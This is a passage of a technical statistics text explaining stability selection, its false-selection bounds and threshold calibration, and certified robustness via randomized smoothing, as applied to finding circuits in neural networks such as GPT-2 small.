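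The original procedure sweeps over a range of penalties instead. For every λ in the range, the researcher works out how often the selector picks component k, which gives a frequency f(k, λ). Meinshausen and Bühlmann call the curve of f(k, λ) against λ a stability path. They keep a component if the highest point on its path reaches the threshold:

kept set = {k : max over λ of f(k, λ) ≥ τ}

The riboflavin test, with six real genes among thousands of shuffled ones, shows how stability paths differ from ordinary Lasso paths, which plot each gene's coefficient against λ. Meinshausen and Bühlmann applied the same reordering of the samples to every shuffled gene, so those genes stayed correlated with one another as in real data.

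On the Lasso paths, three of the six real genes stand out, and the other three are hidden among the shuffled ones. Any penalty weak enough to let in all six also lets in many shuffled genes. The single run that let in 14 shuffled genes used cross-validation, which picks the λ that gives the best predictions on held-out parts of the data. On the stability paths, at least four of the real genes stand out.

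Meinshausen and Bühlmann then added a second source of randomness. On each run, their randomised Lasso multiplies each gene's penalty by a separate random factor, which in this test lay between 1 and 5. All six real genes then rose above every shuffled gene. The exact counts of three, four and six come from reading plots for a single random choice of six genes, so they should not be given much weight.

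Meinshausen and Bühlmann also argue that the choice of λ matters much less with stability selection than without it. Besides the riboflavin paths, they cite a network of 160 genes, where the task was to choose which of the 12,720 possible pairs to connect. At each λ, they adjusted the threshold to keep the expected number of wrong connections below 30. The set of connections kept then stayed nearly the same over most of the range of λ, while the network from a single run changed a great deal.

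The range still matters. *Integrated path stability selection* (2024) warns that as λ approaches zero, many or even all components can reach the threshold, so the lower end of the range needs to be chosen carefully. Taking the maximum also ignores the rest of the path, so a component that reaches 0.7 at a single λ counts the same as one that stays above 0.7 across half the range. *Integrated path stability selection* instead integrates a function of the frequency over the path, so that a brief peak counts for less.

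For many circuit discovery methods, sweeping over a range of cutoffs keeps the same edges as using only the loosest one. If a method ranks the edges once and keeps the top q, loosening the cutoff only adds edges, so every edge reaches its highest selection frequency at the loosest cutoff. For example, sweeping q from 100 to 500 keeps the same edges as fixing q at 500. With the Lasso, variables can leave the model as λ falls, so sweeping λ can keep different variables than fixing it at its smallest value.

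The error bound in *2D Stability Selection* requires tuning settings that are fixed in advance or computed from each half-sample alone. Choosing λ by cross-validation on the full dataset violates this requirement, because the selections on one half then depend partly on the examples in the other.

A well-tuned single run can also rival stability selection. When Beinrucker and colleagues ranked the Lasso's variables by the size of their coefficients, standard stability selection did not consistently find more of the informative ones. Meinshausen and Bühlmann, whose 2010 results seem to contradict this, had ranked the variables by the order in which they entered the model. An informative variable may enter late and still end up with a large coefficient. A fair test should therefore compare stability selection with the best available ranking from a single run.

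### The cost of rerunning the selector

Running a selector on 100 subsamples can take less than 100 times as long as running it once on the full dataset. When there are more variables than observations, the time the Lasso takes grows with the square of the number of observations, so a run on half the data takes a quarter as long. Meinshausen and Bühlmann calculate that 100 of these runs take as long as 25 fits to the full dataset, or about three times as long as tenfold cross-validation. For a selector whose running time is proportional to the amount of data, 100 runs on half the data take as long as 50 full fits. Smaller subsamples save more time when running time grows quickly with the amount of data. With quadratic growth, 100 runs on eighths of the data take less time than two full fits. The runs are independent, so they can be split among several machines.

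Some circuit discovery methods allow a much larger saving. EAP-IG, for example, gives each edge a score on each input and averages the scores over the dataset. Running the model takes most of the compute, and an input's scores do not depend on which other inputs are in the subsample. The researcher can therefore compute all the scores once and store them in a table with a row for each input and a column for each edge. For each run, the researcher then averages a random set of rows and keeps the q edges with the highest averages. For 1,000 prompts and the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, the table takes about 130 megabytes at four bytes per score.

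Anani and colleagues measured the time saved by storing scores on ResNet-101, an image classifier, with neurons as the components. One ordinary circuit search took about 1 second, and 1,000 naive repetitions took 1,007 seconds. With stored scores, the 1,000 runs and the final decisions together took 2.4 seconds, so there is little reason to stop at 100 runs.

Caching works only if each input's scores stay the same whatever else is in the subsample. It fails if the method ablates a component by replacing its value with an average over the subsample, because that average changes from one subsample to the next. The researcher could take the average from a separate, fixed set of inputs instead.

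This shortcut does not work for greedy and iterative selectors, because each choice depends on earlier ones. ACDC removes edges one after another, and whether an edge seems to matter depends on which edges are already gone. If two subsamples lead to different early removals, the later tests take place in different networks, and scores from one cannot be used in the other. Boosting has the same problem, since every step fits the errors left by the steps before it. CMIM (conditional mutual information maximisation), which Beinrucker and colleagues used on the digit images, has it too, because it repeatedly picks the feature that adds the most information to those already picked. They reduced the computation by updating the scores only for the first 10 or 100 picks and choosing the rest of the 1,000 features from the last set of scores.

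For selectors like these, additional runs take substantial computing time. Using fewer runs makes the frequencies less precise, but the error bound for complementary pairs still holds, because Shah and Samworth proved it for any number of pairs.

### The basic loop

The pseudocode below uses complementary pairs and a fixed q. Fifty pairs give 100 runs. If the selector allows caching, the researcher computes the table of scores before the loop, so each call to `selector` only averages rows and ranks columns.

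```
input:  units       independent units (examples, pairs, templates...)
        selector    takes data and q, returns a set of q components
        q           selection size
        pairs       number of complementary pairs, e.g. 50
        tau         threshold, e.g. 0.6 to 0.9

votes[k] = 0 for every component k
h = floor(number of units / 2)

repeat pairs times:
    shuffle units
    half_1 = units 1 to h
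    half_2 = units h+1 to 2h
    for half in (half_1, half_2):
        for k in selector(all data in half, q):
            votes[k] = votes[k] + 1

for every component k:
    f[k] = votes[k] / (2 * pairs)

return f and the kept set {k : f[k] >= tau}
```

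## Setting the threshold and bounding false selections

The basic loop gives a selection frequency for every component, but the researcher still has to choose the threshold τ. A higher threshold removes more of the components selected by chance, but also more of the relevant ones. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved a bound that relates the threshold to the number of false selections, so a researcher can decide how many false selections are acceptable and calculate τ from that number.

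### The 2010 theorem

Let V be the number of irrelevant components in the kept set. In a linear regression, a component is irrelevant if its true coefficient is zero. Under two assumptions, and for any τ above 0.5,

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2τ − 1)p)

Here q is the selection size and p is the number of components. If the researcher tries a range of penalties, q is the number of components that the selector picks for at least one penalty in the range.

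E(V), also called the per-family error rate, is the average of V over many datasets from the same distribution. V can be larger than E(V) on any one dataset, but the chance of making at least one false selection is at most E(V). Because the average is over random datasets, the bound doesn't limit the effect of deliberate edits to the dataset at hand. The certified radius in the next section addresses such edits.

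Suppose a selector returns q = 50 of 1,000 components. With τ = 0.9, the bound is 50²/(0.8 × 1,000) ≈ 3.1 false selections, and with τ = 0.6 it is 12.5. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore divides the bound by four, and so does halving q.

The proof has four steps.

1. On one half of the data, the selector picks any given irrelevant component with probability at most q/p. The selector returns q of the p components on average, so q/p is the average selection probability over all of them. The first assumption is that the selector is no worse than guessing, meaning that its average selection probability is at least as high for relevant components as for irrelevant ones. The average for irrelevant components is then at most q/p. The second assumption, exchangeability, gives every irrelevant component the same probability, so the limit applies to each of them. In the example it is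 0.05.

2. Two disjoint halves both select the component with probability at most (q/p)². The halves have no observations in common, so the two selections are independent and their probabilities multiply. In the example, 0.05² = 0.0025.

3. A component with frequency f has a joint frequency of at least 2f − 1. The joint frequency is the share of splits in which both halves pick the component. Suppose there are 100 splits, and so 200 halves, and f = 0.9. The selector misses the component in 20 halves. Those misses can affect at most 20 splits, so both halves pick the component in at least 80 of the 100. In general, misses affect at most a share 2(1 − f) of the splits, which leaves 2f − 1.

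4. Markov's inequality finishes the proof. It states that a quantity that is never negative and averages m has a probability of at most m/t of reaching t. The joint frequency averages at most (q/p)², and it must reach 2τ − 1 for the component to be kept. The probability of keeping an irrelevant component is therefore at most (q/p)²/(2τ − 1). There are at most p irrelevant components, and adding up their probabilities gives the bound. In the example, 0.0025/0.8 = 0.0031, and 1,000 times this is 3.1.

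The bound is useful because it uses joint frequencies. Applying Markov's inequality directly to the ordinary frequency would only limit false selections to q/τ, the maximum size of the kept set. The extra factor of q/p comes from the independence of the two halves.

### What the assumptions do

Exchangeability means that relabelling the irrelevant components does not change the probability of any pattern of selections among them. In the journal version of their paper, Meinshausen and Bühlmann give the example of irrelevant variables that are independent of everything else, including the outcome. Another example is a joint normal distribution in which all the irrelevant variables have the same covariance with any given variable. In the preprint, Meinshausen and Bühlmann required only that the irrelevant variables be exchangeable among themselves, which is not enough because one of them could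 still be correlated with a relevant variable while the others are not.

This assumption is easy to violate, and the bound can then be far too low. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 components are relevant and that the selector always returns them, along with 30 irrelevant components that closely track them. It fills its last 10 places at random. The selection size is still 50, and the selector is far better than guessing. But the 30 irrelevant components have a frequency of 1, so every threshold keeps them, although the bound at τ = 0.9 is 3.1 expected false selections. The section on wrong components that pass the vote covers how this happens in practice.

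Meinshausen and Bühlmann call the assumption about guessing "quite harmless", and a short calculation supports them. The selector returns at most q irrelevant components on average, even if it never picks a relevant one. Under exchangeability, each irrelevant component therefore has a selection probability of at most q divided by the number of irrelevant components. Using this limit in the proof replaces p in the bound with the number of irrelevant components. If 50 of the 1,000 components are relevant, the bound rises from 3.1 to 3.3.

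Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that exchangeability is perhaps a stronger assumption than one would wish, but they see no way to get equally general error control without a similar one. Shah and Samworth avoid it by bounding the expected number of selected variables that the base procedure has a low probability of selecting, rather than the expected number of false selections.

### Counting unlikely components instead of irrelevant ones

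Shah and Samworth make no use of a division into relevant and irrelevant components. They start from each component's selection probability, the chance that the selector would pick it on a new dataset of size n/2. A component is unlikely if this probability is at most θ. For complementary pairs and any τ above 0.5, they prove that

average number of unlikely components kept ≤ θ/(2τ − 1) × average number of unlikely components in one run

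The proof reuses steps 2 to 4 and omits step 1, the only step that needed the two assumptions. A component with selection probability pₖ is kept with probability at most pₖ²/(2τ − 1), and for an unlikely component pₖ² is at most θpₖ.

The usual choice is θ = q/p, which counts a component as unlikely if its selection probability is below average. One run returns at most q unlikely components on average, so the right-hand side is at most q²/((2τ − 1)p), the same bound as in 2010. For 1,000 components with q = 50 and τ = 0.6, the procedure keeps on average at most a quarter as many unlikely components as a single run on half the data.

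In the example with the 30 tracking components, this version still holds because those components are selected with probability 1 and so don't count as unlikely selections, but it gives no protection against them. Hofner and colleagues argue that little is lost, because a variable that the selector picks more often than average is hard to regard as noise. That is reasonable when the purpose is to predict an outcome. It is less convincing when the question is whether a component plays a causal role, since a high selection probability is not evidence about that.

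Shah and Samworth's bound also holds for any number of complementary pairs, even one. The 2010 theorem is about frequencies over all possible half-samples, and a dataset of just 15 observations has 6,435 of them. With a single pair, a component's frequency exceeds 0.5 only if both halves pick it, which happens with probability pₖ².

A companion result limits the opposite error, which is dropping components whose selection probability is above θ. For τ below 0.5, the average number of these components that the procedure drops is at most (1 − θ)/(1 − 2τ) times the average for a single run. No single threshold gives both guarantees, because the first bound requires τ above 0.5.

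### Shape assumptions

Markov's inequality is exact only when the joint frequency is always either 0 or 2τ − 1. In Shah and Samworth's simulations, the joint frequencies of unlikely components were instead mostly at or near zero, and higher values became steadily rarer. Assuming a distribution with this shape gives a tighter bound.

The weaker version of the assumption is that the distribution of the joint frequency is unimodal, meaning that it has a single peak. With B pairs, and q/p no greater than about 0.58, the bound becomes C × q²/p, where

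C = 1 / (2(2τ − 1 − 1/(2B))) for τ up to 0.75 (and not too close to 0.5)

C = 4(1 − τ + 1/(2B)) / (1 + 1/B) for τ above 0.75

(*Integrated path stability selection* restates the condition with q²/p in place of q/p, which would rule out most practical uses.) For 1,000 components, q = 50 and 50 pairs, the two bounds are:

| Threshold | No shape assumption | Unimodal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 12.5 | 6.6 |
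| 0.75 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.90 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

The stronger version is r-concavity, which also requires the probabilities to fall away from the peak in a regular way. For negative r, raising the probabilities to the power r must give a convex curve. Shah and Samworth use r = −1/2 for joint frequencies and r = −1/4 for ordinary ones. The resulting bound is tighter still and can apply to thresholds below 0.5. It has no formula, so they compute it numerically and publish tables.

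They compared the bounds using the activity of 1,908 genes in 62 tissue samples, 40 from colon tumours and 22 from normal tissue. They repeatedly held out 12 samples and selected genes from the other 50, allowing at most 0.5 unlikely genes on average. With q = 8, the original bound kept 1.1 genes on average and the r-concave bound kept 5.1. Always guessing "tumour" would misclassify a third of the held-out samples. Classifiers built on the selected genes reduced this error rate by 11.6 percentage points with the original bound and 17.5 with the r-concave bound. With a limit of 0.1 and q = 12, the original bound kept almost no genes.

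Shah and Samworth recommend 50 pairs of subsamples and warn that using more may violate r-concavity. Hofner and colleagues explain that r-concavity imposes more inequalities on the distribution as the number of pairs grows, while unimodality does not have this problem. A researcher who has cached the scores and can do thousands of runs should therefore use the unimodal bound or the one with no shape assumption.

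### Which two numbers to fix

The bound connects E(V), q and τ, so choosing any two determines the third. Treating it as an equality and solving for each gives

τ = ½(1 + q²/(p × E(V)))

q = √((2τ − 1) × p × E(V))

Hofner and colleagues advise choosing the limit on E(V) first, then either τ or q, preferably τ. The researcher should then check that the computed third value is sensible, and in particular that q is large enough to include all the relevant components. For τ = 0.9 and E(V) ≤ 1, the second formula gives q = √(0.8p), the default Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest.

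Hofner and colleagues suggest setting the limit between α and pα, where α is a conventional significance level such as 0.05 and p is the number of components. At the strict end, the chance of any false selection is at most 5%. The lenient end allows as many false positives as p separate tests at the 5% level would produce without correction for multiple testing. For 1,000 components, the limits range from 0.05 to 50.

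Their own example shows why the check matters. They compared amino acid use in cells from 17 patients with autism and 18 controls, using a model with 57 candidate terms. Fixing q = 10 and E(V) ≤ 1, they computed thresholds of 0.69 with r-concavity, 0.87 with unimodality and 1 with no shape assumption. But without a shape assumption, the first formula above gives 1.38, and a selection frequency cannot exceed 1. At τ = 1, the bound is 10²/57 = 1.75, so that threshold does not guarantee the limit they set. To get E(V) ≤ 1 without a shape assumption, they would have needed q = 7 or less.

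The choice of bound affected which amino acids they could report. Four had a selection frequency of 100% and passed all three thresholds. A fifth, valine, had a frequency of 97% and passed only the two thresholds based on shape assumptions.

A researcher should choose these numbers before looking at the selection frequencies. The proofs treat the threshold τ as fixed, so someone who sees a component at 0.84 and then lowers the threshold to 0.8 can no longer rely on the bound for 0.8.

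### How the bound performs in tests

Meinshausen and Bühlmann knew that real data would probably violate exchangeability, so they tested the bound on real predictors with artificial outcomes. One dataset had 660 candidate DNA motifs measured for 2,587 yeast genes, and the other was the riboflavin data with 4,088 genes. In each simulation, they chose between 1 and 12 predictors at random, gave them random coefficients, and computed an outcome with added noise. This kept the correlations found in real data while letting them know which predictors were relevant. They ran 20 simulations in each of 72 settings.

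They used τ = 0.6 and q = √(0.8p), or about 23 motifs and 57 genes. With these settings the theorem gives E(V) ≤ 0.8/0.2 = 4, but both the preprint and the journal version give the limit as 2.5, which would need τ = 0.66 or q = √(0.5p). The error does not weaken their conclusion that false selections were "remarkably well controlled" at 2.5, because 2.5 is the stricter limit. Stability selection found almost as many relevant predictors as the Lasso tuned by cross-validation and made far fewer false selections.

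They had also shuffled each gene's values separately in their 160-gene network, which left no real connections to find. With the threshold set to allow at most 30 false connections, stability selection returned very few or none, while single runs returned many. This test is less demanding, because separate shuffling removes the correlations that could break exchangeability.

Hofner and colleagues ran simulations with 100 to 1,000 variables and both independent and correlated designs. False selections exceeded the unimodal bound in 1.2% of settings and the r-concave bound in 4.0%, while the original bound was conservative. Shah and Samworth found one violation of the r-concave bound in the simulations they present, where the average was 1.034 and the limit was 1.

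The bound did much worse in *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017), which tested selectors that pick variables according to a known structure. With the bound set to 1, the ordinary Lasso averaged 0.20 false selections. The group Lasso, which selects predefined groups of variables together, averaged 1.27, and a more elaborate method called SIOL averaged 4.95. The number of false selections also varied widely between datasets. With the same bound, one type of design averaged 12.95 and three others averaged fewer than 0.01.

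A likely reason is that an irrelevant variable in the same group as a relevant one is selected along with it, so the irrelevant variables are no longer exchangeable. Similarly, some circuit searches return only edges that form complete paths from input to output, so they can include an unimportant edge because it connects two important parts. The 2017 results suggest caution in applying the bound to such methods.

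### Tighter bounds

For ordinary selectors, the usual complaint is that the bound is too cautious. *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (Werner, 2022) shows that on noisy data with many variables, the error control can be so strict that no variables are kept. Even relevant variables may be selected infrequently on such data, sometimes less often than irrelevant ones. Werner instead tries a range of thresholds and chooses the one whose kept set predicts best on held-out data. This suits a researcher who cares more about prediction than about false selections. Werner suggests that one can still compute the 2010 bound afterwards from the chosen threshold, but the theorem does not strictly cover a threshold that depends on the data.

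*Integrated path stability selection* keeps the aim of limiting false selections and replaces the rule for keeping components. Each component gets a score for each penalty λ, equal to (2f − 1)ᵐ if its frequency f is at least 0.5 and zero otherwise, with m = 2 or 3. The method averages the score over λ and compares the average with a threshold t. For m = 2, B pairs and a single λ, the bound is

E(V) ≤ (1/t) × (q²/(Bp) + (B − 1)q⁴/(Bp³))

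With 1,000 components, q = 50 and 50 pairs, a frequency of 0.9 corresponds to t = 0.8² = 0.64. The bound is then 0.09, compared with 3.1 from the 2010 theorem. The user has to set only the target for E(V), and the method reports the smallest target at which it would keep each component.

The improvement depends on a stronger condition. For m = 2, the chance that all four halves of two separate splits pick a given irrelevant component must be at most (q/p)⁴. This does not follow from step 1 of the proof, because both splits use the same dataset and so the four selections are not independent. The chance of four selections is at least pₖ⁴, and higher if some datasets favour the component more than others. In that case, an irrelevant component with pₖ equal to q/p violates the condition, so pₖ must be some way below q/p.

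The condition can usually hold when relevant components take up many of the q places. Researchers most need protection from false selections when there are no relevant components, but in that case exchangeability makes every selection probability exactly q/p, and the condition fails for almost any selector whose choices depend on the data.

The simulations are encouraging for datasets with real signals. They covered 24 combinations of model, design and number of features, with 100 datasets each. In nearly every combination, the number of false selections was closer to the target than with the older bounds, and the method found more relevant features. In one example with 200 features, 15 of them relevant, and a target of one false selection, the original bound yielded 2 relevant features, the r-concave bound 3, and the new method 6 with m = 2 and 8 with m = 3. Only the new method with m =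 3 made a false selection, and it made one. But every simulated dataset had at least ten relevant features, so the simulations do not cover the case with none.

On the colon data, with a target of 0.5, the original bound kept 1 gene, the unimodal bound 2, the r-concave bound 7, and the new method 11 or 16. A literature search linked all 16 to colon cancer, but this is weak support because so many genes appear in published cancer research.

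### Choosing the threshold from the data

Other methods choose the threshold automatically. *Automated calibration for stability selection in penalised regression and graphical models* (2021) uses the least stable selector as a baseline, one that gives every component the same chance of selection. For each pair of λ and τ, it classifies the components as stably selected, stably excluded or neither, and calculates how improbable this classification would be under the baseline. It then chooses the pair with the most improbable classification. A constrained version considers only pairs whose bound on false selections is below a set limit.

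This approach finds the settings at which the frequencies separate most clearly into high and low. Like the vote-counting calculation in the first section, it compares the observed frequencies with those expected from purely random picking, so it will give a high score to components that are stable because of a coincidence in the dataset.

*Data-Adaptive Automatic Threshold Calibration for Stability Selection* (2025) estimates τ from the data with a method called EATS. The user then specifies either E(V) or q, and the 2010 formula gives the other. The paper notes that in difficult problems, the estimated threshold and the frequencies of even relevant variables can fall below 0.5. It suggests raising the threshold to 0.5 or using complementary pairs, but neither suggestion is enough as it stands. At exactly 0.5 the formula divides by zero and gives no limit. For thresholds below 0.5, Shah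 and Samworth's basic result limits the components missed, not the false ones kept, though their r-concave bound can limit false selections there.

Like Werner's procedure, automatic thresholds violate the guarantee's assumption that the threshold is fixed in advance. One way to keep the guarantee is to set a minimum threshold beforehand and let the automatic method only raise it. The kept set is then never larger than it would be at the minimum, so the bound for the minimum still applies.

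### The bound for a circuit

The next table gives the bound on E(V) at τ = 0.9 for circuits of various sizes in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges. The unimodal column assumes 50 pairs, and the last column gives the largest possible size of the kept set, q/τ.

| Selection size q | Share of edges | Bound | Unimodal bound | Largest kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 161 | 0.5% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 178 |
| 325 | 1% | 4.1 | 1.4 | 361 |
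| 650 | 2% | 16 | 5.6 | 722 |
| 3,249 | 10% | 406 | 140 | 3,610 |
| 9,747 | 30% | 3,655 | 1,261 | 10,830 |

The guarantee is strong for a selector that returns 161 edges. If 100 edges reach the threshold, on average at most one is false. The guarantee is also useful for the 1–2% circuits that Hanna and colleagues aimed for, where it allows 4 to 16 false edges out of a few hundred.

The bound is informative only for sparse selections. With a 10% circuit, it allows 406 false edges, so if 400 edges reach the threshold, all of them could be false. Raising τ to 1 reduces the bound only to 325, because it is never less than q²/p. With a 30% circuit, false edges could make up a third of even the largest possible kept set. The actual number may be much lower, as it was for the Lasso in most tests, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

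For a fixed τ and E(V), the permitted q grows with the square root of p, so the permitted share of edges is smaller in larger models. If a model has 100 times as many edges, q can be only ten times as large, and the permitted share falls from 0.5% to 0.05%. A researcher who needs a dense circuit to reproduce the model's behaviour can still report selection frequencies, but should not present the bound as evidence that few of the edges are false.

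### What an irrelevant edge is

The theorem is useful only if some edges are irrelevant. In a regression, an irrelevant variable has a coefficient of exactly zero, but in a neural network, ablating almost any edge changes the output slightly. If an edge is irrelevant only when it has no effect at all, then practically no edges are irrelevant, V is always zero, and the theorem is trivially true.

One alternative is to call an edge irrelevant if its true average effect is below some cutoff. This is closer to what circuit researchers mean, but it makes exchangeability implausible, because an edge just below the cutoff has nearly an even chance of being selected on each half, while an edge far below it has almost none.

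The effect on the error can be worked out for a selector that keeps edges with an average score above a fixed cutoff. Suppose an edge's true average is below the cutoff by a negligible amount. As the previous section showed, the averages of random halves have variance s²/n around the full dataset's average, and that average has the same variance around the true value. If the averages follow a normal distribution, the edge's selection frequency is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is at least 0.9 in 10% of datasets and at least 0.6 in 40%.

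If 50 edges are in this position, about five of them will be kept at τ = 0.9. With q = 161, the 2010 bound would have been at most one. The problem is limited to edges close to the cutoff. An edge whose true average is one standard error (s/√n) below the cutoff reaches a frequency of 0.9 in only about 1% of datasets. These false selections are also the least harmful kind, since their effects are almost large enough to count as relevant. But a network with many small effects could have a large number of edges near any cutoff.

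Shah and Samworth avoid the question by counting components that the selector is unlikely to pick, and they argue that defining signal and noise precisely does not help in understanding the procedure. Their version applies to circuits without any assumption about which edges matter, as long as the examples are independent. For q = 161 and τ = 0.9, it guarantees that the kept set contains, on average, at most one edge that the selector would pick on fewer than 0.5% of new half-size datasets.

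That is a narrower claim than "at most one false edge", because it doesn't cover edges that the selector would pick 5% or 20% of the time, which most researchers would also want to exclude. The researcher can raise θ to cover such edges, but the bound, θq/(2τ − 1), rises in proportion. It is 10 edges for θ = 0.05 and 40 for θ = 0.2, out of a kept set of at most 178.

The bound also extends to sets of edges defined without reference to selection probabilities. *2D Stability Selection* proves a version for any set of components fixed in advance, such as edges that earlier ablations on separate data found to have negligible effects. "Irrelevant" then has a causal meaning, but the bound depends on how often the selector picks those edges, which the researcher has to estimate.

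## Certifying components against edits to the dataset

The bounds on false selections are averages over many datasets, so a researcher cannot use them to check whether an edge is in the circuit only because of one badly chosen prompt. Anani and colleagues offer a guarantee for a single concept dataset. They identify components whose majority vote across subsamples would stay the same even if someone changed up to r of the dataset's examples in any way. The number r is called the certified radius.

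Their paper cites no work on stability selection. The guarantee comes from randomized smoothing, a technique developed to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the classifier get them wrong.

### Randomized smoothing

A smoothed classifier makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on the copies and returns the most common answer. If two images are nearly identical, their noisy copies are hard to tell apart, so the ordinary classifier gives each answer about as often for one image as for the other. A large majority for one image therefore guarantees at least a narrow majority for the other. In the version Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, the noise is Gaussian, and the size of the majority determines how far the pixel values can move before the answer could change.

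Gaussian noise makes no sense for data such as computer programs, whose bytes are codes rather than quantities. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) provides a similar guarantee for malware detectors, which an attacker can try to evade by inserting, deleting or substituting bytes. The method deletes each byte with a fixed probability and takes a majority vote over the shortened files. Random deletion is enough to protect against all three kinds of edit. With a deletion probability of 99.5%, the median certified radius on one test set was 137 bytes, and accuracy was only two to three percentage points lower than without smoothing.

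Circuit discovery needs a decision for every component, whereas a malware detector gives one answer per file. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, faced the same problem in image segmentation, where a model assigns a class to each pixel. A single pixel on the border between a car and the road can prevent a guarantee for the whole image. They therefore let the smoothed model abstain on any pixel whose most common class does not have a probability above a threshold τ. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies the same rule to maps of how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's decision.

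Anani and colleagues combine random deletion with abstention. The concept dataset replaces the file, and its examples replace the bytes. Each component is like a pixel with two possible classes, "in" and "out".

### The algorithm

Let g be a component's inclusion probability, the chance that the selector returns it on a random subsample of the concept dataset. This is the selection frequency that a researcher would get from an unlimited number of subsamples. The decision for the component is

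in, if g > τ

out, if 1 − g > τ

abstain, otherwise

where τ is at least 0.5. With τ = 0.95, a component is "in" if the selector returns it on more than 95% of subsamples and "out" if the selector returns it on fewer than 5%. Since nobody can compute g exactly for a realistic dataset, the algorithm estimates the decisions as follows.

1. Delete each example independently with probability d, run the selector on the examples that remain, and record which components it returns. Repeat this n₀ times.
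2. For each component, guess "in" or "out", whichever was more common.
3. Draw n fresh subsamples in the same way, and count how many agree with the guess.
4. Calculate a p-value, the probability that at least this many subsamples would agree if the true rate of agreement were only τ.
5. If the p-value is at most α divided by the number of components, return the guess. Otherwise, abstain.

The circuit consists of all the components with the decision "in". If the components are neurons, it also includes every edge between two of them. The circuit excludes "out" components, which the selector consistently rejects, and "abstain" components, which the selector selects inconsistently or for which the researcher has drawn too few subsamples to be sure.

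Step 3 uses fresh subsamples so that a guess isn't tested on the same votes that suggested it. Dividing α by the number of components is the Bonferroni correction for multiple tests, which limits the chance of even one unjustified "in" or "out" to α. The correction works however strongly the components' votes are correlated, which matters because every component's votes come from the same subsamples.

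Anani and colleagues use n = 1,000 and α = 0.001. The selector can choose from 3,840 neurons in their version of ResNet-101, so each p-value must be at most 0.00000026. For τ = 0.95, at least 982 of the 1,000 subsamples have to agree with the guess. Without the correction for the number of neurons, 971 would be enough. The 100 subsamples usual in stability selection would be too few to certify any component, because a unanimous vote would have a 0.6% chance of occurring at a true rate of 0.95. Certifying a component takes at least 296 subsamples, even if the vote is unanimous.

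A researcher can recover some of the lost components with the Holm correction, which Fischer and colleagues also tested. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α divided by the number of components, the next with α divided by one less than that number, and so on until a test fails. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never certifies fewer components. In their simulations, its advantage grew with the number of components.

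### Deriving the radius

The certified radius depends only on the threshold and the deletion probability:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log d⌋

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. To see where the formula comes from, suppose someone replaces r examples in the dataset. Run the selector on the original and the edited dataset side by side, deleting the same positions from both. With probability dʳ, the deletions remove all r of the replaced examples. The two subsamples are then identical, so the selector returns the same components. The results can differ only in the other runs, which make up a share 1 − dʳ of the total. If g′ is the inclusion probability on the edited dataset, then

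g′ ≥ g − (1 − dʳ)

A component with the decision "in" has g > τ. It keeps its majority if g′ stays above one half, which is certain as long as

τ − (1 − dʳ) ≥ 0.5, or equivalently dʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

Taking logarithms gives the formula. The inequality changes direction because log d is negative. The same argument works for a component with the decision "out" if we replace g with 1 − g.

This argument holds for any selector, and the bound cannot be tightened without more information about the selector. For example, a selector might return a certain edge unless the subsample contains one particular mislabelled prompt. On a dataset without that prompt, g = 1. If someone swaps the prompt in, it appears in a share 1 − d of the subsamples, so g′ = d, which is the lowest value the inequality allows for one replacement.

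The argument for added examples is similar. With probability dʳ, the deletions remove all r added examples, leaving an ordinary subsample of the original dataset. For removed examples, one can treat the original as the edited dataset with r examples added. The table gives the results for each kind of edit, with the radius for τ = 0.95 in the last two columns.

| Edit | Lowest possible g′ | Majority is safe if | Radius, d = 0.6 | Radius, d = 0.99 |
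|---|---|---|---|---|
| r examples replaced | g − (1 − dʳ) | dʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ | 1 | 59 |
| r examples added | dʳg | dʳ ≥ 1/(2τ) | 1 | 63 |
| r examples removed | 1 − (1 − g)/dʳ | dʳ ≥ 2(1 − τ) | 4 | 229 |

These conditions match the ones derived by Huang and colleagues, who count edits from the altered file back to the original. Their entry for insertions therefore applies to removed examples, and their entry for deletions applies to added ones. They also prove that no mixture of r edits can do more damage than r replacements, so the formula for replacements covers every combination.

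Anani and colleagues use d = 0.6 and τ = 0.95 for image classifiers. The formula gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, which rounds down to 1. One replacement can lower a component's inclusion probability by at most 0.4, from just over 0.95 to just over 0.55, so the component is still included in a majority of subsamples. Two replacements can lower it by 0.64, so the component may no longer be included in a majority. For d = 0.99 and the same threshold, the formula gives 59.5, which rounds down to 59. Each replaced prompt is then in only 1% of the subsamples, so it takes many replacements to affect half of them.

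The next table gives the radius for other settings. The last column is the largest radius for any threshold below 1.

| d | Examples kept per 100 | τ = 0.75 | τ = 0.85 | τ = 0.90 | τ = 0.95 | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 28 | 42 | 50 | 59 | 68 |

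The deletion probability matters far more than the threshold. Because τ must be below 1, certifying r edits requires dʳ to be above 0.5. At d = 0.6, two edits give 0.6² = 0.36, so no threshold can certify more than one edit. Any threshold from 0.90 upwards certifies exactly one, so raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 does not increase the radius. Certifying two edits takes a deletion probability above 0.71. At d = 0.5, the closest equivalent of the half-samples in stability selection, no threshold can certify even one edit.

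The radius is measured in whatever unit the researcher deletes. Huang and colleagues point out that their method can delete whole machine instructions instead of single bytes, and the radius is then a number of instructions. Circuit researchers could do the same with prompt templates. With 100 templates, d = 0.95 and τ = 0.95, deleting each template together with all its prompts would protect the majority votes against changes to any 11 templates. If the researcher deletes single prompts instead, replacing a template that has ten prompts counts as ten edits.

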